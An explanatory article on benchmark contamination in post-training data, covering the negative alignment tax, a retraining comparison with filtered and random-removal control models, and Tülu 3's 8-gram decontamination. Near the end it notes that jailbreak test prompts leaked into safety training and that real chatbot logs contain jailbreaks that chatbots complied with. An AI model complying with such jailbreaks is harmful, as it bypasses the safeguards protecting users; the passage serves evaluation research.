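# Retraining on decontaminated data to explain score differences between instruct and base models

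## What the difference between an instruct and a base score can mean

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first phase in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. An instruct model is the same model after post-training, a much shorter second phase that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers often test both on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, while in HumanEval the model writes short Python functions, which the tester then runs.

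The instruct model often scores higher than the base model. If the base model scores 40 and the instruct model 60, the instruct-minus-base difference is 20 points. Some people see a positive difference as good news for AI safety, because it suggests that training a model to behave well also made it more capable. This is usually called a negative alignment tax.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark test items or close variants of them in training data, could explain at least part of the gap. Post-training data comes from many sources, and some of it contains the benchmark's own questions. A model trained on a question and its answer tends to do well on that question whatever its general ability. The direct way to measure how much contamination contributes is to remove the overlapping material, fine-tune the same base model on the rest, and compare the two fine-tuned models' scores.

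### Post-training and its data

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a post-training recipe with three training stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses and learns to produce similar ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and earns a reward only when its answer is right.

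According to *Tülu 3*, the project announcement from the research institute Ai2, the team made the preference pairs by having several models answer each prompt and asking GPT-4o to grade every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the "chosen" response, and the team picked the "rejected" one at random from those with lower averages.

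This data makes up the fine-tuning mixture, the set of prompts and responses from many datasets on which developers fine-tune a base model. The SFT part of the Tülu 3 mixture holds 939,344 prompts. According to Ai2, 57% come from public sources and 43% are synthetic data generated by its team. The public sources include real conversations between users and chatbots, prompts written by volunteers and paid annotators, and a large compilation of older language-processing tasks. Benchmark questions can enter the mixture through any of these sources.

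### How the alignment tax got its negative

The alignment tax, in the sense relevant to benchmark scores, is the capability a model loses through alignment training. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worried that people might be tempted to settle for an AI that doesn't robustly try to do what they want if one that does is less competent.

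In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured whether alignment lowers benchmark scores. Their main intervention was only a long prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models from about 10 million to 52 billion parameters with and without it. On two Python coding tests, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Askell and colleagues headed the discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the idea that alignment could raise scores as well as lower them is almost as old as the measurements. They also cautioned that more intensive interventions might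 still reduce performance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with SFT on demonstrations by hired labelers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): labelers rank the model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on the commonsense test HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in further training on pretraining text. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the tax describes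 a drop in benchmark scores, not in quality as the labelers judged it.

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite result for large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to models of a range of sizes and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. Small models scored lower after RLHF, which the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'", while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher, which it calls "alignment bonuses". The paper notes that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

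In those results, the large models' bonus appeared in zero-shot testing, where the prompt contains only the question. In few-shot testing, where the prompt also includes worked examples before the question, the RLHF models did about the same as their base models. Those examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires. If the advantage disappears once the base model has that information, a good part of it probably didn't come from extra knowledge or reasoning ability.

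Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later clarified the terms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which separates the loss of performance from the expense of developing an aligned model and from the delay before release. There is a performance tax on a capability when the pretrained model performs at level Z and the aligned model at a lower level Z′. Leike noted that researchers had mostly measured this tax as the drop in benchmark scores after fine-tuning, and that a rise corresponds to a "negative performance tax". He also suggested measuring it as the extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, the tax is 100%.

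*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, gives the fullest argument for the negative tax. It defines the term as a system being more capable "by virtue of its alignment properties". Its main example is RLHF, which it says the big laboratories all use because it makes their products better, whatever their views on existential risk. It also describes GPT-4 as far more useful and far more aligned than the GPT-4 base model.

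Commenters objected to the comparison. One expected capabilities to improve if raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. This is a good objection, because the alternative to an aligned model is usually a model with the same post-training minus the safety part. Hardly anyone would ship a raw base model. The post's defenders replied that RLHF inherently improves alignment and capability together, and that it accounts for much of the difference in behaviour between GPT-4 and its base model. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is related to alignment.

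The objection is stronger for recent mixtures than it was for the RLHF of 2022. Maths and coding prompts make up about half of the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, and safety and refusal prompts about 12%. When a model fine-tuned on that mixture gets better at maths, the obvious explanation is the 334,252 maths prompts. Even if the whole gain is real, "negative alignment tax" is an odd name for it. In the later training stages, maths and safety scores moved in opposite directions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues report that GSM8K rose from 76.2 after SFT to 87.6 at the end of training, while the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 85.5.

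The older, positive sense is also still in use. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses "alignment tax" to describe how catering to human preferences can impair a model's handling of multi-turn dialogue.

### What can push an instruct score above its base

Post-training may have taught the model something new or made it better at using what it already had, and these are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with no significant amount of code in it. The largest model's HumanEval score went up. But the same model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt included a couple of code examples. So the ability was already there, and RLHF had made it easier to bring out, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation doesn't add a new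 skill, but it is a real improvement for a user who types a bare question.

An instruct model may also score higher because it has practiced the task. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and it uses 25 types of constraint. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new instructions covering all 25 types and put 29,980 of them, with responses, into the SFT mixture. Even if none of them copies an IFEval question, they give the instruct model thousands of examples of the same kinds of exercise, which the base model has not had. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of solutions that end in a clearly marked final number will lose fewer points to a scoring script that can't find its answer.

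A higher instruct score can also come from leaked test items. Evol CodeAlpaca is a public dataset of coding problems with solutions, and Lambert and colleagues found that it overlapped with HumanEval. They made a decontaminated version and trained on that. Anyone who trained a coding model on the original and then reported its HumanEval score would have trained on test material, perhaps without knowing it. This kind of leak raises only the instruct score. A leak in the pretraining data is a different problem, since both models have been trained on it.

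Finally, the prompt may suit one of the two models better. Askell and colleagues noticed that Lambada accuracy depended strongly on how they formatted the questions, and that the format changed scores much more than the alignment prompt they were studying. A tester who happens to pick a format that suits a chat model can produce a score difference between instruct and base models without any difference in ability.

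Several of these causes can affect the same benchmark at once, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The causes also need different remedies. Better prompting of the base model addresses elicitation and prompt fit. Testing on a benchmark whose scores the developers did not look at while building the model helps expose narrow practice. Filtering the mixture and training again addresses leaks, and if the filter removes only leaked items, it should leave the other three causes roughly unchanged.

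### Why the recipe has to be open

Only someone who has the training mixture can filter it and retrain the model. Outsiders can probe a closed model for signs that it memorized leaked HumanEval problems, but they cannot remove those problems from the training data and measure how the coding score changes. The developer could do this, but the public would have to trust the result it reported.

For a long time, the developers of nearly every leading model kept their post-training data private. Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, in November 2024 and found that none of the top 50 had released its post-training data. Ai2 gave this as a reason for publishing everything, arguing that secrecy makes it harder to understand how particular fine-tuning strategies affect performance.

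The Tülu 3 release shows what an outsider needs. It includes the SFT and preference mixtures, the RLVR problems, the training and evaluation code, the decontamination tool and the model after each training stage. The models are built on Llama 3.1 base models, whose weights anyone can download. The release also names the original of each dataset that the team cleaned. A researcher who wants the comparison needs those names because the published mixture is already filtered, so they have to put the contaminated originals back in and train on that version as well.

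Open training recipes let researchers retrain a model without the leaked material and measure how much contamination changed its scores. Retraining can also show in which cases an instruct model's apparent gain over its base model, called a negative alignment tax, remains after the leaked material is removed.

People who have looked at the evidence lean towards one of three views:

- Filtering costs little, so models trained on cleaned mixtures score about as well as models trained on the originals, and most of the gain over the base model has some other source than leaks.
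- Leaked test items inflate scores substantially, and the usual filters understate the problem because they miss questions that someone has reworded.
- Practice on the task explains most of the gain, which therefore survives any filter for test items while still exaggerating how much more capable the model has become in general.

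## How the retraining comparison works

The full experiment uses four models:

- B is the base model.
- U is the unfiltered model. The experimenter fine-tunes B on the whole mixture, including any test material in it.
- F is the filtered model. The experimenter deletes every example that a filter matches to the benchmark and fine-tunes B on the rest.
- R is the random-removal control. The experimenter deletes as many examples from each source as the filter did, but picks them at random from those the filter did not flag, and then fine-tunes B on the rest.

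F and R therefore train on equally many examples, but R still trains on the leaked ones.

If S(U) stands for U's score on a benchmark, S(B) for B's score and so on, then the apparent gain from post-training is S(U) − S(B). Putting F in between splits it in two:

S(U) − S(B) = [S(U) − S(F)] + [S(F) − S(B)]

Let S(B) be the base model's score, S(U) the score after post-training on the unfiltered data, and S(F) the score after post-training on the same data with the flagged material removed. The total gain, S(U) − S(B), always equals [S(U) − S(F)] + [S(F) − S(B)], because S(F) cancels out. S(F) − S(B) is the surviving gain, the improvement that post-training still produces without the flagged material. S(U) − S(F) is the drop in score from filtering, which may not all be due to contamination.

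### Why the comparison needs a random-removal control

Filtering removes test material, but it also makes the mixture smaller, and a model trained on less data may score lower for that reason alone. The size of the drop varies a lot. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), which studies mislabeled examples in classification tasks and not leaks, reports that deleting 829 of 2,337 training examples at random cut the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) from 0.644 to 0.523. Deleting the same number of examples that looked mislabeled raised it to 0.658. On another dataset, deleting 1,841 examples at random lowered F1 only from 0.935 to 0.933.

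The control separates the two effects of filtering:

S(U) − S(F) = [S(U) − S(R)] + [S(R) − S(F)]

U and R are both trained on all the leaked material, but U has more ordinary data, so S(U) − S(R) is the drop in score from training on less data. R and F have training sets of the same size, but different examples were removed from each, so S(R) − S(F) estimates how much leakage raises the score.

A control with randomly deleted examples can change the conclusion. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that deletes training examples expected to make a model misbehave. The filter removed 244 of 1,000 examples, and the researchers also trained models with 244 random examples removed. Filtering reduced misbehavior more than random deletion did on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Random deletion did better on GPT-4.1, so there is no reason to credit the filter's choice of examples for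 any improvement on that model.

R is an imperfect control. Its score depends on which examples the random draw deleted, so the experimenter should ideally repeat the draw. If the filter flags a whole dataset, that source has no unflagged examples to delete, so the experimenter has to delete from a similar one. A bigger worry is that flagged examples may be unusually good teaching material. A leaked maths problem with a careful solution could teach the model how to solve similar problems, and S(R) − S(F) would include that benefit.

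Experimenters can also replace the deleted material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes pretraining experiments that filter out text related to dangerous biology. The team replaced the filtered documents with others that a keyword list had flagged but a more careful classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. A similar replacement could work for leaked maths problems if experimenters can find substitutes of the same kind and quality.

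### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the filter matches 200 of them to something in the fine-tuning mixture. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of items answered correctly.

| Model | 200 overlapping items | 800 other items | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (base) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| U (unfiltered) | 72 | 54.5 | 58 |
| R (random removal) | 71.5 | 54 | 57.5 |
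| F (filtered) | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The apparent gain is 58 − 40 = 18 points. Lost data explains 58 − 57.5 = 0.5 points of it, and leakage explains 57.5 − 54 = 3.5. The other 14 points remain after filtering.

Without R, the experimenter would have attributed 4 points to leakage instead of 3.5. That error is small here, but with a small mixture or an aggressive filter it could account for most of the measured difference.

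The 14 surviving points could come from practice on the task or from a prompt that suits chat models, rather than from new ability. They would also include the effect of any leaked items that the filter missed. If a bad prompt lowers B's score, the surviving gain comes out too high, but the 3.5-point estimate for leakage doesn't change because it doesn't use B.

### Splitting the test

There is a second way to estimate leakage, which needs only U and F. The experimenter divides the test into overlapping items and other items, and measures how much the score changes from F to U on each part:

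leakage = share of overlapping items × (change on overlapping items − change on other items)

In the example, the score rises by 18 points on the overlapping items and 0.5 on the others, so the estimate is 0.2 × (18 − 0.5) = 3.5 points, which matches the estimate from R. The 18 here is unrelated to the 18-point apparent gain. U gets 36 more of the 200 overlapping items right than F does, and only 4 more of the other 800.

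Economists call this kind of calculation difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used it to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that text. The method assumes parallel trends, which here means that both groups of items would have changed by the same amount without a leak. The two groups don't need to be equally difficult.

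That is an advantage over methods that don't retrain anything. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) defines the "estimated performance gain" as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that show no overlap. For U this is 58 − 54.5 = 3.5 points, which happens to be right because the overlapping items in the example are no easier than the rest. Suppose instead that F scored 62 on the overlapping items and 52 on the others, and that the leak had the same effect as before. U would then score 80 and 52.5. The whole-benchmark scores would still be 54 and 58, but the estimated performance gain would rise to 5.5 points because the overlapping items are easier. The split test would still give 3.5. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only show a correlation, but it avoids the expense of training extra models.

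Another method that takes little compute is to reword the test items and see if the model does worse, but this can miss most of a leak's effect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on data that included 100 leaked GSM8K questions and kept another 100 questions out of training. On average, accuracy improved by 25 points more on the leaked questions than on the others. When they reworded the questions, the advantage was still 19 points. Comparing only the original and reworded versions would therefore have revealed just 6 of the 25 points of contamination.

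Their experiment also shows why the split test should start from F. Opoku and Banahene measured changes from before fine-tuning to after it, and fine-tuning damaged the models' general arithmetic. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the unleaked questions. That model had the largest leakage effect of the four, 46 points on average, and much of it arose because fine-tuning lowered scores on the other questions but not on the leaked ones. F and U have both been fine-tuned, so most of this kind of damage should cancel when they are compared.

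Parallel trends can fail when accuracy is near 100%. In an experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Opoku and Banahene's model ended up answering all 100 leaked questions correctly. The measured effect was 49 points, and a stronger leak could not have raised it much. Similarly, if F already gets nearly all the non-overlapping items right, extra data can't improve accuracy on those items much.

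### When a leak helps on the other items

The split test treats the non-overlapping items as unaffected by the leak. If training on some test items also raises scores on the rest of the benchmark, the split test subtracts that gain and underestimates the leak's effect. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on reworded versions of some test items and found that accuracy on the benchmark's other items rose by up to 22 points. Fine-tuning on material that was only similar in topic gave no such gain.

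The estimate from R does include this spillover. Suppose that in the invented example U had beaten F by 2.5 points on the other 800 items, with lost data still accounting for 0.5 of that. U would then score 59.6 overall and R 59.1, so the control would give a leakage estimate of 59.1 − 54 = 5.1 points. The split test would give 0.2 × (18 − 2.5) = 3.1. The 2-point difference is the spillover. A difference too large to be noise therefore suggests that the model learned something about the whole benchmark from the flagged examples.

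*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) shows how much spillover can vary. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instruction data mixed with leaked benchmark items, each repeated three times, and compared it with a clean model trained on the same number of examples. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the leak raised accuracy by 69 points on the leaked items and 59 points on other items from the benchmark. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the rises were 44 and 7 points. A split test would attribute only the difference between the two rises to leakage, about 10 points on TruthfulQA and 37 on MMLU, even though the leak raised accuracy more on TruthfulQA.

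Whether the 59 points count as contamination depends on what is being measured. They exist only because test items were in the training data, so they count when judging how far to trust the published score, but not when estimating how much the model memorized. For this reason, *CoreEval* (2025) reports two figures, one that mixes memorization with a better understanding of the task and one meant to isolate exposure to the test set.

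To isolate the effect of memorization, an experimenter can train both models on similar questions. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) split each benchmark randomly in half, then trained the contaminated model on the half used for testing and the clean model on the other half. Both models became familiar with the style and subject of the questions, so the remaining difference in their scores came from having seen the particular test questions.

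*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) extended the random split. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each, where only a private fact determines which answer is correct. He trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so each task was leaked to exactly one copy. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Easier leaked tasks can't explain this gain, because every task was tested both with and without exposure. But no amount of skill could solve the tasks without the leaked fact, and accuracy without exposure was about 25%, the same as guessing. We therefore can't infer much from these effect sizes about a benchmark that a capable model can mostly solve without leaked data.

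### How much a leak could add at most

Before training anything, it's possible to work out a limit on the damage. A leak can at best turn every overlapping item into a correct answer, and the model would have got some of those right anyway. So:

maximum inflation = share of overlapping items × (1 − clean accuracy on those items)

Clean accuracy is F's accuracy on the overlapping items, or an estimate of it if F doesn't exist yet. In the invented example, the limit is 0.2 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.092, or 9.2 points, and the actual leakage was 3.5 points. If only 2% of the items had overlapped, the limit would have been under one point, so a leak of those items could not have explained much of an 18-point gain.

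The most a leak can raise scores depends on the share of benchmark questions that match the training data, which can be much larger than the share of training samples removed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that decontamination removed about 0.09% of the post-training samples for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 models. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks that the team checked. If a clean model would have answered 70% of the matched questions correctly, the leak could have added at most 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, to accuracy across all the questions. The limit for a single benchmark could be much higher, since the matches were in 22 of the 30 benchmarks and may be concentrated in a few.

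The real effect can be far below the limit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, was contaminated in Llama 3's pretraining data, but it reports virtually no effect on the score. This result comes from the clean-subset method rather than retraining, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of U and F would be.

The limit also covers only the items that the filter matched and leaves out spillover to the rest of the benchmark.

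### Noise from training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different scores, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of s points between seeds, and the experimenter trains k models on each version of the data. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then:

s × √(2/k)

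For example, if s is 1 point and there are three seeds per version, the standard error is 0.82 points. The 3.5 points of leakage in the invented example are more than four times that, so they would be fairly clear. The 0.5-point effect of lost data would be too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points, half that effect, would take 32 seeds per version. In practice, an experimenter can usually show that the effect of lost data is small, but can't measure it.

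The size of s depends on what is being measured. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.66 points in accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks. Varying which training documents a random control kept added up to 0.45 points of variation. In Opoku and Banahene's experiments, however, the measured effect of a leak on a single set of 100 questions varied by 8 to 9 points across four seeds of the same model. With that much variation, a single run of each kind would be almost useless for detecting a 3.5-point effect.

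Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise, but it shrinks the effect of leakage in a single benchmark faster. If one of twelve benchmarks leaked and its score rose by 3.5 points, the average rises by only 3.5 / 12 = 0.29 points. If seed noise is independent between benchmarks, it falls by a factor of only √12, about 3.5. An effect of 4.3 standard errors on its own benchmark is then 1.2 standard errors in the average. A finding that filtering did not change the average is therefore compatible with serious contamination of one benchmark, so the score for each benchmark should always be available.

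A good way to measure the noise is to compare two versions that have no real difference. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) did this with conventional machine-learning methods by running two clean pipelines with different seeds. For random forests, a method based on decision trees, changing the seed changed which algorithm looked better about 10% of the time. The equivalent here is to train U twice with different seeds and treat the difference between the two scores as the noise floor.

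### Noise from the choice of questions

A benchmark is also only a sample of the questions it could have included. With n independent questions and accuracy p, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For F in the invented example, that is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 3.8 points.

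For two models tested separately, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For U and F it is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval around their 4-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. On this calculation, the experimenter couldn't rule out that filtering made no difference, even with 1,000 questions.

Because U and F answer the same questions, they can be compared with the paired analysis that Miller recommends. It uses the difference on each question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models. Suppose U is right and F wrong on 80 questions, while F is right and U wrong on 40. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error is now 1.1, and the interval runs from about 1.9 to 6.1. Models fine-tuned from the same base on nearly the same data should agree on most questions,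 so pairing should reduce the standard error a lot.

The formula for the standard error changes when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP. Sampling the model's answers at random adds further noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it.

Paired tests show how much the difference between two particular trained models might change with other questions. They don't account for seed noise, which is how much that difference might change if someone trained both models again. Conversely, Opoku and Banahene found that adding three seeds to each model did not narrow their interval for how much of the leak's effect carried over to reworded questions, because every run used the same questions.

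Question sampling doesn't matter when the only goal is to measure how much contamination raised the published score on one fixed benchmark. If both models answer all 1,000 questions, there are no others to generalize to. Seed noise still matters, because the goal is to estimate the leak's effect across training runs, not just in one.

Reported error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. Its method also includes equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. These tests matter for anyone who wants to claim that filtering does not lower scores, because failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence if the experiment could easily have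 missed a 3-point difference. An interval that lies entirely within, say, one point of zero would be stronger evidence.

### What has to stay the same

For the comparison to work, U, R and F must differ only in their training data, so all three must start from the same checkpoint (saved weights) of B. If that checkpoint was pretrained on leaked items, filtering the fine-tuning mixture won't remove their effect.

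Training length is less straightforward, because F has fewer examples than U. F gets fewer training steps than U if both make the same number of passes through the data, and it repeats some examples more often if both train for the same number of steps. *Deep Ignorance* used equal training length, letting its filtered models go slightly past one full pass to match the baseline's 550 billion tokens. The choice makes little difference between R and F because their training sets are the same size, which is another reason to base the leakage estimate on R.

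Hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, should be identical too. If the developers tuned them using U's benchmark scores, the settings may suit U slightly better. Tuning each model separately is fair only if each gets the same number of attempts. If training has several stages, the experimenter must either filter the data for every stage or compare the models after SFT. Otherwise, leaked benchmark data in the DPO or RLVR stage could reintroduce the contamination that the SFT filter removed.

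U, R and F also need the same chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies), evaluation prompt and scoring script. Differences in these can change scores more than any plausible leak would. Opoku and Banahene first tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a limit of 320 tokens per answer, and it scored 71%. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and let the scoring script accept a second answer format, the model scored 93%.

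Even identical settings can favor one model. If filtering removes many short solutions, F may write longer answers than U and hit the token limit more often. F would then lose points because its answers were too long, and the experimenter might mistake the loss for evidence of leakage. Checking how many of each model's answers were cut off or unreadable before comparing scores can help avoid this mistake.

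### Removing the overlap at both ends

An experimenter can also remove overlap by dropping the overlapping items from the test, which needs no new training. In the invented example, U scores 54.5 and B scores 40 on the other 800 items, so the gain is 14.5 points, close to the 14-point gain that remains after retraining. But U has still trained on the leaked material, so its score includes any spillover to those 800 items. Retraining removes the spillover but adds seed noise.

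Kim and colleagues did both in a study of pretraining. It doesn't involve instruct models, but the check would work the same way for a fine-tuning mixture. They tested whether a model does better on a benchmark when its training text uses similar words. From a large web corpus, they kept the 20% of documents whose vocabulary best matched seven commonsense and science benchmarks, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on a sample of them. It averaged 62.39% on those benchmarks, 4.13 points higher than the 58.26% averaged by a model trained on randomly chosen documents.

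Leaked questions were an obvious alternative explanation, since documents containing a benchmark's questions also tend to share its vocabulary. Kim and colleagues looked for runs of 13 consecutive words that appeared in both the corpus and the benchmarks. They first dropped the 161 matching test items, out of 36,934, and rescored the existing models. The gain was practically unchanged at 4.16 points. Then they deleted the matching documents, 0.13% of the corpus, repeated the selection on the rest, and trained new models from scratch. The new models scored 62.17% and 58.77%, a gain of 3.40 points.

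The gain therefore fell by 0.73 points after retraining, but this fall can't simply be attributed to leaks. Most of it came from the random control, which improved by 0.51 points, while the other model lost only 0.22. Each of these scores comes from a single training run. The standard error of the 0.73 is about 0.9, based on the standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report for the two kinds of model (0.26 and 0.56 points). The result is consistent with leaks contributing nothing, but also with leaks contributing 2 points.

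Kim and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out contamination as an explanation at both ends. This seems right for exact copies, since 3.40 points is far more than the noise. But both checks used the same 13-word match, so reworded questions could pass through both.

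## The case that filtering costs little

Tülu 3, released in November 2024, makes the most detailed argument that filtering does little harm to performance. Lambert and colleagues found test material in several datasets they wanted to use, including a coding dataset that overlapped with more than two thirds of HumanEval. They removed what they found, and their scores fell only slightly.

The filtered mixture also did better than the team's previous one, Tülu 2. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 60.1 over twelve benchmarks, while a model of the same size trained on the Tülu 2 mixture averaged 48.3. If fine-tuning raised scores mostly by leaking test questions, a mixture without the obvious leaks shouldn't have produced such a large improvement.

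### How Tülu 3 looks for leaks

The Tülu 3 filter finds runs of eight tokens (8-grams) that a test question shares with a training prompt. Every token in a shared run counts as matched. If more than 50% of the question's tokens match the same training prompt, the filter treats the question and the prompt as overlapping.

Take this invented test question, and treat each word or number as one token:

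"A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 5 days?"

The question has 20 tokens. Suppose a training prompt is identical except that it has 7 in place of 9. The eight tokens before the changed number and the eleven after it still match, for a total of 19 out of 20, so the filter catches the copy.

If the prompt also has 15 in place of 12, the first part of the sentence breaks into pieces shorter than eight tokens, which no longer count. The last eleven tokens still match, and they make up 55% of the question, just enough for the filter to remove the prompt. If the 5 changes as well, the longest shared run is nine tokens, or 45%, and the prompt stays in the training data.

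Lambert and colleagues also tried matching whole texts and comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can in principle find paraphrases, but the team found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question that was merely similar. They settled on matching 8-grams, which caught cases such as maths problems with changed numbers.

The filter searches only the prompts. Developers often have a language model write new responses to old prompts, so the original response may not be in the training data anyway.

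The team counted a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. Four matches are enough for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Datasets below the threshold keep their overlapping examples, so each could still leak up to 2% of a benchmark.

The team dropped every dataset contaminated with an unseen benchmark. If a dataset overlapped with a benchmark used during development, they dropped the whole dataset when this did not significantly affect the model's performance. Otherwise, they deleted only the matching examples.

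### What the filter found

Lambert and colleagues kept cleaned versions of five contaminated datasets. The table shows how much of each benchmark overlapped with the original dataset and how much of that dataset they removed.

| Dataset | Share of benchmark questions that overlap | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval 70.7% | 3.5% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% | 11.3% |
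| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% | 0.7% |

Filtering removed only 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca's examples, but those examples overlapped with 116 of HumanEval's 164 problems. That is roughly 3,900 of about 111,000 examples, or more than 30 per leaked problem, because the dataset contained many near-copies of the same problems.

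The last three datasets leaked safety tests. Do-Anything-Now, for example, consists of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to ignore its restrictions. A model trained to refuse exactly these prompts will probably score well on the test but may not refuse new jailbreaks any better. Contamination can therefore inflate the measured safety benefit of alignment training as well as its apparent effect on capability.

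A leaked safety prompt can also have the opposite effect. WildChat contains real conversations, and some users paste jailbreaks into chatbots. If the chatbot complied, training on that conversation teaches the model to comply too. The effect depends on the response, which the filter doesn't examine.

The team left some datasets out entirely, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. It overlapped with 90.3% of Do-Anything-Now, 17.7% of HumanEval and 10.3% of MMLU. The rules required the team to drop it because it also overlapped with 18.7% of AGIEval English, one of the unseen benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues warn that datasets of real chatbot use are likely to contain benchmark questions.

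### How much these leaks could have added

The formula for maximum inflation gives an idea of the damage that an unfiltered mixture could have done. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered SFT mixture scored 31.5% on MATH. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions, the most that the leak could have added is:

0.182 × (1 − 0.315) = 0.125, or 12.5 points

That is a lot for a model that scores 31.5%. With the maximum effect, its MATH score would have been 44%.

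HumanEval had a much larger overlap but less room for improvement. Lambert and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the model's ten attempts worked. The filtered model solved 86.2%, so leaks could have added at most 0.707 × (1 − 0.862) = 0.098, or 9.8 points. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems with stricter tests, it scored 81.4%, and the limit is 13.2 points. The filtered model averaged 93.1% on the safety tests, so leaks could have raised that by at most 6.9 points.

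If all of these leaks had their maximum effect at once, the average over the twelve benchmarks would rise by:

(12.5 + 9.8 + 13.2 + 6.9) / 12 = 3.5 points

The filtered Tülu 3 model is 11.8 points ahead of the Tülu 2 model, so even the worst case is fairly small compared with the improvement the team achieved without the leaked material. The calculation leaves out spillover and missed leaks, and it assumes that the leaked questions are of average difficulty.

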